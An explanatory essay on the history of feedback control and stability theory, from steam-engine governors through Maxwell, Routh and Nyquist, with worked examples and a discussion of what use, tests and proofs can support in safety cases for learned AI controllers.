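# Feedback control before stability theory, and what its history suggests for safety claims about AI controllers

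## Feedback, stability and the support for a safety claim

Feedback control is the practice of measuring what a machine does and using the measurement to correct what it does next. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots work this way. Engineers built and sold feedback devices such as the steam-engine governor for decades before anyone could prove that one would settle at its target instead of swinging back and forth around it. Some controllers are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is also difficult to know in advance whether these controllers will work as intended.

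### An engine and its regulator

A steam engine that should turn at 100 revolutions a minute speeds up when some of the machines it drives are disconnected, because the load falls. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes the early remedy, the centrifugal governor, in which two weighted balls spin with the engine's shaft. As the shaft turns faster, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows, the balls drop back, and the throttle opens again.

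This is a feedback loop, in which the system's measured output adjusts its next input. The engine is the plant, the process being controlled. The governor is the controller, which sets the adjustment. Its gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error, so a high-gain governor moves the throttle a long way when the engine runs slightly too fast. Course notes such as the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* also distinguish the sensor, which measures, from the actuator, which acts on the plant. Here the balls are the sensor and the throttle valve is the actuator.

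Under feedback control, speed affects the throttle, which in turn changes the speed. Åström and Murray warn that this circularity makes ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning unreliable and that feedback systems often behave counterintuitively. A short calculation can show this.

### How a sensible correction can make things worse

Suppose the governor acts once a second, and each action removes a fraction k of the current error in speed. The number k is the gain, and

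next error = (1 − k) × current error.

With k = 0.5, the error halves every second. With k = 1, it is gone after one second. With k = 1.5, the governor overcorrects, so an engine running 10 rpm too fast is 5 rpm too slow a second later, then 2.5 rpm too fast. The error changes sign each time but still halves in size. The error shrinks toward zero for every k between 0 and 2, because 1 − k then lies between −1 and 1.

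Now let the reading be one step old. The governor follows the same rule, but applies it to the speed of a second ago:

next error = current error − k × previous error.

With k still at 1.5, a sudden drop in load pushes the engine 10 rpm above its target. For the first second, the old reading still shows no error, so the governor does nothing. Then the governor cuts the speed by 15 rpm, which leaves the engine 5 rpm too slow. The reading still shows the engine running 10 rpm too fast, so the governor cuts another 15 rpm, which leaves the engine 20 rpm too slow.

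| Step | Error (rpm), no delay, k = 1.5 | Error (rpm), one-step delay, k = 1.5 | Error (rpm), one-step delay, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 36.25 | −1.25 |
| 7 | −0.08 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −44.4 | 0.63 |

The growth rate of the swings can be found from solutions in which each step multiplies the error by the same number z, which must satisfy z² − z + k = 0. For k above ¼, the two values of z are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √k each step. For smaller positive k, the error shrinks without oscillating. The delayed loop therefore settles only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 1.5, the oscillation grows by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%, each step. At exactly k = 1, the error runs 10,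 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats, a sustained oscillation that engineers call hunting.

*Faster Consensus via a Sparser Controller* (Ballotta and Gupta, 2023) gives the limit for longer delays. The paper studies networks of devices that must agree on a common value, but the equations separate into copies of the delayed rule above. If the reading is τ steps old, the gain must stay below 2 sin(π/(2(2τ + 1))). This limit falls as the delay grows, from 2 with no delay to 1 with one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten.

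Gentle correction is not always enough to keep a system stable. The engine in this example holds its speed when the governor does nothing, but some plants, like a broom balanced on a palm, run away if left alone. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) includes a simple plant whose deviation grows by itself at a rate ρ. Past a certain delay, which is shorter than 1/ρ, no gain can stabilize it. For example, if ρ is 2 per second, no gain works when the delay is half a second.

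A workshop might test the k = 1.5 governor on a bench with an instant-reading gauge. The error would halve each second, and the governor would pass. Bolted to an engine with a slow linkage, the same governor would shake the machine harder every second. No inspection of the governor would reveal the fault, because the governor is identical in both places and the fault lies in its combination with the linkage. Such lags are common. Åström and Murray point out that even a good household thermostat allows for them by switching the heater off before the room reaches its set temperature.

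A prudent designer therefore leaves a stability margin, which is the amount by which a loop's gain or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable. With a one-step delay and k = 0.5, the gain could nearly double before hunting began. At the same gain, the loop would remain stable with a two-step delay, but not with a three-step delay.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

From here on, "stable" means that disturbances to a loop die away instead of growing or persisting. Åström and Murray call this asymptotic stability, and use "stable" for a weaker property, that a system starting near its target stays near it. The loop that repeats forever at k = 1 is stable only in their weaker sense.

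Stability also does not guarantee that an engine runs smoothly or safely. With no delay and k = 1.9, an error of 10 rpm becomes −9, then 8.1, then −7.3. The loop is stable, but the engine's speed swings above and below its target as the error slowly shrinks. And a governor can hold an engine steadily at a speed too high for its flywheel to withstand.

Calculating the system's motion step by step, as in the table, shows what happens after one disturbance. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, covers all disturbances at once. Its value is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every motion of the system. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese compare it to energy in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. A system that keeps losing energy everywhere except at the target has to end up there.

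For the governor without delay, the square of the error will do. When a system moves in steps, the test is whether the quantity is smaller at the next state than at the present one. Here the next error is (1 − k) times the current one, so

V(now) − V(next) = k(2 − k) × error².

The right-hand side is positive exactly when k lies between 0 and 2. At k = 1.5, every step removes three quarters of V. The argument holds whether the error is a thousandth of a revolution or a thousand revolutions, without anyone having to test either case.

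In the delayed loop, the squared error does not always fall, even at the well-behaved setting k = 0.5, where the table shows the error going from 0 at step 3 to −2.5 at step 4. The loop is still stable at that setting, but the squared error is the wrong function to prove it, because the current error alone no longer determines what happens next. A function that works is V = x² − xy + ky², where x is the current error and y is the previous one. For k above ¼, V is positive unless both errors are zero, and a line of algebra shows that each step multiplies it by exactly k. So V falls whenever k is between ¼ and 1, which proves stability for that range. At k = 1.5, V grows by half each step, which matches the 22% growth in the error itself because V is quadratic in the errors.

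Åström and Murray note that, under certain conditions, every stable system has a Lyapunov function. A routine calculation finds one for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. Finding one for other systems can be hard, and researchers now train neural networks to help.

Each of these proofs is correct about the loop it describes. But an engineer who left the delay out of the equations would have a valid proof that the k = 1.5 governor is stable, even though the actual engine would tear itself apart.

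### What use, tests and proof each cover

An engineer who claims that a controller is safe can support the claim with a record of use, designed tests or a proof, each of which covers different things.

A record of use covers only the conditions the controller has met. If a thousand engines have run for years without hunting, that is good evidence about those engines, with their loads and linkages, but much weaker evidence about an engine with a new linkage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of a computer program likewise depends on its environment, so an operating system that is dependable at one site may not be at another.

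A failure-free record also builds confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who has no prior opinion about a system and has watched it run for a time T without failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is T/(T + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For the record alone to give an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, one would need to observe a billion first, which is about 114,000 years of operation. A large fleet shortens the wait, and prior knowledge can help a great deal. When designers change a trusted machine a little at a time and leave each version in service long enough to learn from it, they can sometimes reach very high reliability without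 proving anything. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for conventional engineering, but warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another that was not built for it.

Designed tests cover the conditions that somebody chose to try. Their advantage over waiting is that testers can pick rare and harsh conditions before anyone's life depends on the result. If a machine's behaviour changes smoothly, engineers can also learn something about lighter loads from a test under heavy load. They can infer less about untested conditions from a software test, because software's output can jump between two neighbouring inputs. Further testing also brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to expose the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average interval between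 failures by a factor of less than four.

Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt was now whether the simulated surroundings were right and whether the program that marked each run as a pass or a failure could be trusted. Likewise, more hours of bench testing without the delay would not have helped the governor's buyer.

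Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a model meets a specification in every case the two cover. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do, for example that after any jump of up to 10 rpm the speed returns to within 1 rpm of the target in ten seconds and never passes 130 rpm. Closed-loop verification applies this to the controller and plant together over time. This matters for the governor because its rule, "take off 1.5 times the reading", is the same with and without the delay, so a proof about the controller's outputs alone could not show whether the loop is stable.

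Proofs can contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make these much rarer. They thought a more fundamental weakness was that a proof is about a formal description, while the product runs in the real world. Bridge builders and boilermakers allow for this mismatch by adding more strength than they calculate is necessary, but it is often unclear what the equivalent would be for a program. It is hard to say how large the problem is in practice. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

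### Safety claims, safety cases and AI controllers

A safety claim states that a system's chance of causing a given harm, in given conditions, is acceptably low. "The governor is safe" is too vague to qualify. A more precise claim would be that, with readings at most two steps old, the governor has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of letting the engine pass 130 rpm. The supports for this claim can depend on one another. A proof can cover the loop's mathematics, but only measurements on real linkages can establish that readings are never more than two steps old, and only years of service will show whether wear makes them older.

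A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the established engineering definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should write them too.

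Combining several kinds of evidence in one argument helps, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the gain is seldom dramatic. Some regulators have responded by limiting what a claim may assume. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow claims to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software looked. Plants that needed a lower failure rate had to use separate safety mechanisms to achieve it.

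An AI controller is a learned system that acts on a process and whose next inputs depend on what its actions did. Examples include a small neural network that steers an aircraft, the software of a driverless car, and a language-model agent, in which a model trained on text issues a command to a computer, receives the result and issues the next command. "Controller" is used here in the engineering sense of the part of a feedback loop that sets the adjustment, not a person or program that keeps an AI in check.

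Such systems do not fit traditional safety cases well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes those cases as depending on a design that follows a fixed specification and does not change after approval. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without the knowledge of the company that built a product on it. After such an update, the safety evidence applies to a controller that is no longer in use.

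For a governor, an autopilot or a language-model agent, we can ask what its makers claimed was safe, whether use, tests or proof supported the claim, and where that support failed.

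## Steam-engine governors from Watt to Routh

James Watt first put a governor on a steam engine around the end of 1788. He had no theory of how it would behave, but he knew that a similar device worked in flour mills. English engineers had installed tens of thousands of governors by 1868, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a condition for whether a governed engine would settle to a steady speed or keep oscillating.

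### Two centuries or eighty years

How long practice preceded theory depends on which device counts as the first. *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) begins with a water clock from Alexandria in the third century BC, in which a float valve kept the water at a constant level. The earliest known case in modern Europe is a furnace that Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch engineer working for James I of England, built in the early 1600s. When the furnace grew too hot, expanding alcohol pushed up a column of mercury, which raised a rod and closed a damper, and the fire died down. According to Francis Bacon, Drebbel built the furnace for alchemy. Drebbel believed he could turn base metals into gold by holding them at a steady temperature for long enough. He also used the regulator in incubators.

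In England in 1745, Edmund Lee patented the fantail, a small windwheel set at right angles to a windmill's main sails. When the wind shifted, it caught the small wheel, which turned the cap of the mill until the main sails faced the wind again. Lee's patent also included sails that tilted in strong winds, but Mayr does not count these as feedback because nothing in the mechanism measured the mill's speed. In 1787 Thomas Mead added a way to measure it, using spinning weights that swung outwards as the mill sped up and reduced the area of its sails.

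In May 1788 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, saw a related device at the Albion Mill in London and described it to Watt in a letter. By November Watt and his colleagues had adapted it to the steam engine. They tried to keep it secret and asked their first customers to hide it from view. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* dates the first copy to 1793. Mead's patent already covered most of the governor, and Mayr and Bissell agree that Watt did not patent it, though some later histories say he did.

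The table shows how many years separate three of these devices from three steps in the theory: the astronomer George Biddell Airy's analysis of unstable telescope drives, Maxwell's condition for simple governors, and the mathematician Edward Routh's general test. Drebbel died in 1633, so the figures in his row are minimums.

| Starting point | To Airy (1840) | To Maxwell (1868) | To Routh (1877) |
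|---|---|---|---|
| Drebbel's furnace (by 1633) | 207 years | 235 years | 244 years |
| Lee's fantail (1745) | 95 years | 123 years | 132 years |
| Watt's governor (1788) | 52 years | 80 years | 89 years |

For eighty years, from Watt to Maxwell, a major industry depended on feedback that nobody could analyse. The figure of "two centuries" counts from Drebbel and is a weaker basis for comparison, because for most of that period there was little practice for a theory to explain. Mayr found only occasional reports of furnaces like Drebbel's until 1783, when a Parisian inventor named Bonnemain built a better regulator and used it to hatch chickens for the city's markets.

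### Three faults and the inventors' remedies

Watt's governor never held an engine at exactly the right speed, because it could change the throttle opening only when the speed changed. If the arms of a simple flyball governor pivot on the centre line of the shaft, the balls settle at a depth g/ω² below the pivot, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the shaft's speed in radians per second. At 60 revolutions a minute the depth is about 25 cm, and at 63 it is about 22.5 cm. Each speed therefore has one ball height, and each ball height has one throttle opening. An engine under a heavier load needs more steam, so the throttle must open wider. For that the balls must hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. Engineers call this lasting error offset. Critics at the time said that such a device could moderate an engine's speed but could not regulate it.

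Slow response was another fault. The balls had to measure the speed and also supply the force that moved the valve. *Control* (Åström and Kumar, 2014) describes the resulting compromise, in which heavy balls push harder but react sluggishly. Running the governor faster gets more force from the same balls but makes them move less. At 200 revolutions a minute they hang only 2.2 cm below the pivot, and a 5% rise in speed lifts them by about 2 mm.

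In 1858 Charles Porter got around this by adding a heavy weight that slid on the shaft and pulled down on the linkage. With equal arms and a central weight nine times as heavy as one ball, the depth becomes ten times as great, and the balls again move far enough to work a valve. According to *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (Bennett, 1996), Porter's design could run at much higher speeds and produce larger forces. Thomas Pickering in 1862 and William Hartnell in 1872 used springs, which also made the governor smaller.

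Offset has a remedy too, and versions of it predate Watt. A ball in a spinning parabolic bowl can rest at any height when the bowl turns at one particular speed, and at any faster speed it climbs until something stops it. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens and Robert Hooke devised a governor that used this property. *The Early Development of Control Theory* contains a proof that their design removes offset. Around 1790 the Périer brothers in France got the same effect with water flowing into a vessel, and in the 1840s Werner and William Siemens did it with differential gears. In all these designs, the valve keeps moving as long as the speed is wrong. This is now called integral action, because the valve's position depends on the sum of past errors.

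Integral action makes hunting more likely. The valve stops moving when the engine returns to its target speed, but it stays in the position it reached during the error, so the engine overshoots the target. Bissell reports that designers of governors without offset often had stability problems. Plain governors also hunted, and complaints about them go back to the early nineteenth century.

Inventors tried to fix these faults with new mechanisms. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID Controller*, counts thousands of governor patents over the century, few of which came into use. Even so, Bissell writes that by 1900 an engineer could buy an effective governor for a wide range of jobs.

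Histories of control often give the number of governors in use in 1868 as about 75,000. Åström and Kumar, who write "more than 75,000" and refer to England, take the number from page 74 of Stuart Bennett's 1979 history of control engineering. Because that source was written 111 years after the date, the figure is safer as an order of magnitude than as a count. (Bennett's 1993 paper gives the same number for the automatic controllers sold in the United States between 1925 and 1935.) The 1868 figure shows that engine owners found governors worth buying, but it can't be used to derive a failure rate because it doesn't include how many governors hunted.

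### Telescopes and a spinning coil

The people who first analysed hunting mathematically were mostly scientists who needed their instruments to run steadily. The French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet wrote down equations for governors in 1826 and 1836 but could not derive a condition for stability. Airy, the Astronomer Royal, needed a telescope to turn steadily to stay on a star as the Earth rotated. In 1840 he showed that the feedback device driving it could become unstable. According to *The Early Development of Control Theory*, he found that a centrifugal governor tends to resonate, which makes the whole loop less stable. In 1851 he published conditions for stable operation, but so tersely that Bennett says nobody can tell how he reached them.

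Maxwell came to the subject through electricity. He and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin were measuring the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, with a coil that had to spin at constant speed. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* explains that Jenkin's governor controlled the spinning. As Jenkin adjusted the governor to act more strongly, it corrected the speed more and more quickly, until it began what Maxwell, in *On Governors*, called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

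Maxwell thought that inventors missed such behaviour because they attended only to the way a machine "is designed to act". His paper treats a disturbance as a sum of simple motions, each of which can grow steadily, die away steadily, oscillate with growing swings or oscillate with shrinking swings. A good governor allows only motions that die away, with or without oscillation.

### Maxwell's condition for Jenkin's governor

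In Jenkin's machine, weights on the shaft pressed outwards against the rim of a loose wheel. Above a certain speed, their friction dragged the wheel round, which tightened a brake on the shaft. Another weight pulled the wheel back when the speed fell. This weight hung in a thick liquid, which resisted quick movements.

Let v be the shaft's speed above its normal value, and let u be the angle through which the loose wheel has turned from its resting position. For small disturbances, Maxwell's equations become

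M dv/dt = −Fv − Gu

B d²u/dt² = Fv − Y du/dt.

M is the inertia of the machine and B that of the loose wheel. F is the friction between them per unit of excess speed, G is the braking force per unit the wheel turns, and Y is the damping from the liquid. Friction and the brake slow the shaft in the first equation, while friction turns the wheel against the liquid's resistance in the second. The wheel can come to rest only when v is zero, so the governor has no offset.

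The real friction depends on the square of the speed. Maxwell replaced this curve with a straight line, on the grounds that the speed stays within narrow limits. This step, called linearisation, makes the problem solvable but limits the result to small disturbances.

Now look for motions in which v and u both vary as e raised to the power st. Substituting this into the two equations leaves a cubic equation for s:

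MBs³ + (MY + FB)s² + FYs + FG = 0.

The motion corresponding to a solution s dies away if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. A nonzero imaginary part means the motion oscillates. The governor is stable when all three solutions have negative real parts.

Maxwell printed the condition for this without a derivation, but one takes only a few lines. Divide the cubic by MB and call the result s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ = 0. All the coefficients are positive, so no positive number or zero can solve it. Every cubic has at least one real solution, so this one has a negative solution, −r. The cubic then splits into (s + r)(s² + bs + c), and multiplying out gives

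a₁ = r + b, a₂ = rb + c, a₃ = rc.

Since a₃ and r are positive, c is positive too, and the other two solutions have negative real parts exactly when b is positive. The three relations above also give

a₁a₂ − a₃ = b(r² + a₂).

The bracket is positive, so b is positive exactly when a₁a₂ is larger than a₃. Putting the physical quantities back in gives Maxwell's condition:

(Y/B)(F/M + Y/B) > G/B.

For a machine with M = B = F = 1, the condition becomes Y(1 + Y) > G. With damping Y = 1, the governor is stable for any braking strength G below 2. Halving the damping to 0.5 lowers this limit by more than half, to 0.75. The next table shows how long the slowest-fading part of a small disturbance takes to halve at each of these two levels of damping, in arbitrary time units.

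| Braking strength G | Damping Y = 1 | Damping Y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | halves in 12 | halves in 3.3 |
| 0.15 | halves in 2.1 | halves in 4.4 |
| 0.5 | halves in 3.2 | halves in 13.6 |
| 1 | halves in 5.7 | doubles in 16.7 |
| 2 | oscillates forever | doubles in 4.3 |

The Y = 1 column matches what Jenkin saw. Strengthening the brake from 0.05 to 0.15 makes the governor settle about six times as fast. An experimenter encouraged by this would strengthen the brake again, but further increases would first slow the settling and then make the machine hunt. Brake strength and damping have to be judged together, because more damping can also slow the settling. With the weakest brake, the heavily damped governor takes almost four times as long to settle as the lightly damped one.

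Maxwell advised hanging the weight in a thicker liquid if the oil on the axle did not supply enough damping. His equations include only resistance proportional to speed, as in oil. Dry friction instead holds a joint still until the force on it has built up, then lets it jump, and Bissell names this kind of nonlinear friction as a cause of hunting. An engine with a sticky governor could therefore satisfy Maxwell's condition and still not settle.

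### From three solutions to any number

Maxwell got no further than cubics. (Bennett credits him with equations of the fourth degree as well, but Maxwell himself wrote that he had not completely solved anything above the third.) He tried a more complicated governor, which combined Jenkin's with one by the physicist William Thomson and led to an equation of the fifth degree:

s⁵ + ps⁴ + qs³ + rs² + st + k = 0, with s multiplying the fixed coefficient t in the fifth term.

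Maxwell found two conditions that a governor of this kind must meet to be stable, pq > r and pt > k, but could not show that meeting them was enough. He then added, "This compound governor has been constructed and used," so people had already run a machine whose stability he could not establish.

The two requirements are in fact not enough. The equation

s⁵ + s⁴ + 2s³ + s² + 3s + 1 = 0

meets both, since 2 is greater than 1 and 3 is greater than 1. Yet two of its solutions describe growing oscillations.

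Maxwell wrote that he hoped mathematicians would take up the problem of finding general conditions for stability. In 1875 the University of Cambridge made "The criterion of dynamical stability" the subject of its Adams Prize, with Maxwell as one of the examiners. Edward Routh won the prize in 1877 with a method that finds these conditions without solving the system's characteristic equation.

His method starts by writing alternate coefficients in two rows. To get each new row, take the two rows above it, multiply the lower one by whatever number makes its first entry equal the upper one's, subtract it from the upper row, and drop the leading zero. For the equation above, this gives:

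| Row | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | |
| 5 | 3 | | |
| 6 | 1 | | |

The number of sign changes down the first column equals the number of solutions with positive real parts. Here the sign changes twice, going into row 4 and leaving it. For a stable machine, every entry in the first column is positive. The same arithmetic applied to a cubic gives Maxwell's condition.

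Continental engineers worked on the problem separately. Ivan Vyshnegradskii, who directed the Technological Institute in St Petersburg, analysed an ordinary steam engine with a flyball governor and published a stability condition in 1876. Åström's *Governors and Stability Theory* lists the four design rules that followed. Heavier balls, less friction in the governor, a lighter flywheel and a smaller "nonuniformity" (the amount by which the engine's steady speed varies with the load) all bring an engine closer to hunting. A maker working by instinct who polished the joints to make a governor more sensitive, or fitted heavier balls to work a stiffer valve, was therefore reducing the engine's stability margin.

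In 1893 Aurel Stodola, an engineer in Zurich, used Vyshnegradskii's method on a high-pressure water turbine. The method handled a third-order model, meaning one that leads to a cubic equation, but a realistic model of the turbine was seventh-order. No general formula exists for solving equations above the fourth degree. Stodola took the question to a colleague, the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, who soon produced a test that works for any degree. It uses determinants, which are single numbers calculated from square arrays of the equation's coefficients. Neither man knew of Routh's work at the time. In 1911 Enrico Bompiani showed that Routh's test and Hurwitz's are equivalent.

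The difficulty of the mathematics explains only part of the delay. The French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the underlying problem about the roots of equations in the 1850s, more than a decade before Maxwell's paper, but Åström notes that neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew of his solution.

### What engineers did with the theory

Most British engineers made no use of the stability conditions for decades. Åström quotes Bennett's judgement that knowledge of them stayed for many years within a scientific circle that included Maxwell, Thomson, Airy and Siemens. One reason is that Maxwell wrote about laboratory instruments and said little about the ordinary engine governor. Cambridge was a partial exception. The University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution* suggests that students there learned to analyse the stability of governors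 from about Routh's time, and reproduces an 1897 examination paper with a question on the subject. Even so, Bissell finds that few engineers anywhere in the nineteenth century studied the dynamics of a feedback system. Porter, Pickering and Hartnell improved the governor through workshop practice.

The theory had more effect where it was written for engineers. Stodola published Hurwitz's test in an engineering journal in 1894, a year before Hurwitz's own paper appeared. Åström and Kumar say that Vyshnegradskii's work strongly influenced turbine control, and they connect this to the electrical industry, whose demands were too strict for purely empirical methods. Max Tolle's German textbook on regulating engines came out in 1905, and its later editions included Hurwitz's test. For a working engineer with no mathematician to consult, the gap between Watt's governor and a usable theory was therefore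 closer to 120 years than to eighty.

Even an engineer who knew the test had reason to find it frustrating, because it needs a number for every inertia, friction and force in the machine. Bennett points out that it also doesn't show how close a stable machine is to hunting, or how to stabilize an unstable one. Telephone engineers solved much of that problem in the 1930s with Nyquist's criterion, which is based on measurements.

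### Alchemy and artefacts

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as dyes and glass, but he worried that people were now building systems for health care and public debate with methods they could not explain. He asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied publicly that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. For example, he wrote, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

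The governor's history strongly supports LeCun on the order of events. Mayr calls feedback control an instance of "technology giving birth to science", and Maxwell learned about hunting from a machine that was already doing it. If Boulton and Watt had waited for a proof, the factories of the Industrial Revolution would have had no governors. Practice was still ahead of theory in 1933, when an engineer named A. Ivanoff complained that automatic temperature control was "a vast practical edifice on negligible theoretical foundations". Bennett responds that the builders had a different kind of foundation, their close observation of how skilled human operators worked.

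Relying on governors before stability theory existed was reasonable because of other features of the technology; their early use alone does not show that it was safe. Hunting was easy to see and hear, and it began soon after someone changed the machine. Maxwell noted that the swings grow only until the governor reaches the limits of its motion. An owner whose engine hunted could usually undo the last adjustment and carry on, and the next inventor could learn from the failure. Some mistakes with AI systems may be harder to notice or to survive.

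The record also supports Rahimi's request for simple theorems. After eighty years of experiment, inventors had good governors but could not explain why making one faster or more sensitive would suddenly make it worse. A simplified model of three equations explained this and supplied a remedy, even though it held only for small disturbances and did not describe the whole engine.

Rahimi's comparison applies literally to Drebbel's furnace, which he built for alchemy. By Mayr's account, the regulator seems to have worked fairly well. Its success was good evidence that Drebbel could hold a furnace at a steady temperature, but no evidence that a steady temperature would turn lead into gold.

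## Amplifiers, autopilots and factory controllers between 1907 and 1945

By 1911 mathematicians had two equivalent tests for stability, Routh's and Hurwitz's, but few people who built controllers used either. Two groups of engineers then ran into hunting again. Telephone engineers at AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, developed a general theory of it within five years of inventing their feedback amplifier. Makers of autopilots and factory controllers worked mostly by intuition until the Second World War, but still sold a great many devices that worked.

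### Black's amplifier

A telephone signal fades as it travels, so a long line needs amplifiers. A vacuum tube does not magnify large and small signals in quite the same proportion, and each amplifier passes its distortion on to the next. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* gives an example where one amplifier's gain varies by 1% either way over the range of the signal, and the variation after a hundred such amplifiers in series is about 75%. AT&T's first transcontinental line of 1914 carried one conversation and needed three to six amplifiers. Its coaxial system of 1941 carried 480 conversations and needed 600 amplifiers over the same distance.

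On 2 August 1927 Harold Black, a Bell Labs engineer, was crossing the Hudson River by ferry when he thought of a way to remove the distortion. He sketched it on a page of his newspaper. The idea was to build an amplifier with far too much gain and feed part of the output back to the input in reverse, so that it subtracts. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by μ and the feedback circuit returns a fraction β of the output, the overall gain is

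μ / (1 + μβ).

With μ = 10,000 and β = 1/100, the overall gain is 99.0. If ageing tubes halve μ, the overall gain falls only to 98.0. It stays close to 1/β, and β depends on resistors and capacitors, which are much steadier than tubes. Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, reported a gain that changed by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1%, when the supply voltage rose from 240 to 260 volts. He estimated that an ordinary amplifier of similar size would have changed by about 0.7 decibels, or 8%.

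The difficulty was "singing", the telephone engineers' word for hunting. Black at first suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever some tone came back around the loop in step with itself and at least as strong as when it started, but his experiments did not fit this. According to Kline's *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, Black had also devised a design rule to prevent singing. Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T who conferred with him in May 1928, thought the rule too strict and began his own analysis.

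Meanwhile, Black's patent application was held up for more than nine years. The US Patent Office objected, citing technical papers, that a loop's gain had to be less than one; Black's was 100 or more. The British office treated the application like one for a perpetual-motion machine. Black recalled that his side overcame the objections with evidence that 70 of the amplifiers were working. AT&T had run that many in a chain at Morristown, New Jersey, and this record of use correctly contradicted the accepted theory.

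### Why a large signal can come back and still die away

The examiners' objection was reasonable. Suppose a signal comes back reversed and ten times as large. A pulse of size 1 becomes −10 after one trip, then 100, then −1,000. Nyquist found it puzzling that such a series could add up to something finite. His explanation, which Åström reproduces, was that these numbers describe each trip after it has had time to build up fully, while at any given moment the later trips have barely begun.

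An example from Nyquist (1932), in *Regeneration Theory*, makes this exact. Take a loop with a single lag, in which a pulse fades as e^(−t) when there is no feedback. With reversed feedback ten times as strong, the nth extra trip contributes

e^(−t) × (−10t)ⁿ / n!

at time t. However large 10t is, n! eventually outgrows its nth power, so the later terms shrink. The whole series adds up to e^(−11t). The feedback that looked explosive makes the pulse fade eleven times as fast.

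### Nyquist's criterion

More complicated loops need a general rule, and Nyquist's rule starts from a measurement. An engineer opens the loop at one point, feeds a pure tone into one side of the break, and compares it with what comes out the other. The returning tone has the same frequency but a different strength, and it lags by part of a cycle. The engineer plots it as a point whose distance from the origin is the relative strength and whose angle is the lag, with 360° for a full cycle. Repeating this at frequencies from zero up to where almost nothing comes back gives a curve.

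The loop K/(s + 1)³ can serve as an example. It describes three equal lags in a row, as when a heater warms a tank, the tank warms a pipe and the pipe warms a thermometer. For a tone of frequency ω, each lag divides the strength by √(1 + ω²) and adds a delay of arctan ω. With K = 4, the measurements would look like this:

| Frequency ω | Returning strength | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 80° |
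| 1 | 1.41 | 135° |
| 1.23 | 1.00 | 153° |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 180° |
| 3 | 0.13 | 215° |

The controller subtracts what comes back, so a tone that returns half a cycle late reinforces itself. A tone that returns half a cycle late at exactly its original strength can keep going forever. On the plot, this is the point −1. Nyquist's criterion is that the loop is stable if the curve, together with its mirror image, does not go around that point. (Nyquist counted the reversal as part of the loop, so his own critical point was +1. Hendrik Bode, a mathematician at Bell Labs, later moved it.)

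In the example, the curve crosses the 180° line at a strength of 0.5, inside the critical point, so the loop is stable. Doubling K doubles every strength, so the curve runs through −1 at K = 8 and the loop is stable for K below 8. Maxwell's condition for cubics gives the same limit, since the equation here is s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + K = 0 and 3 × 3 must exceed 1 + K.

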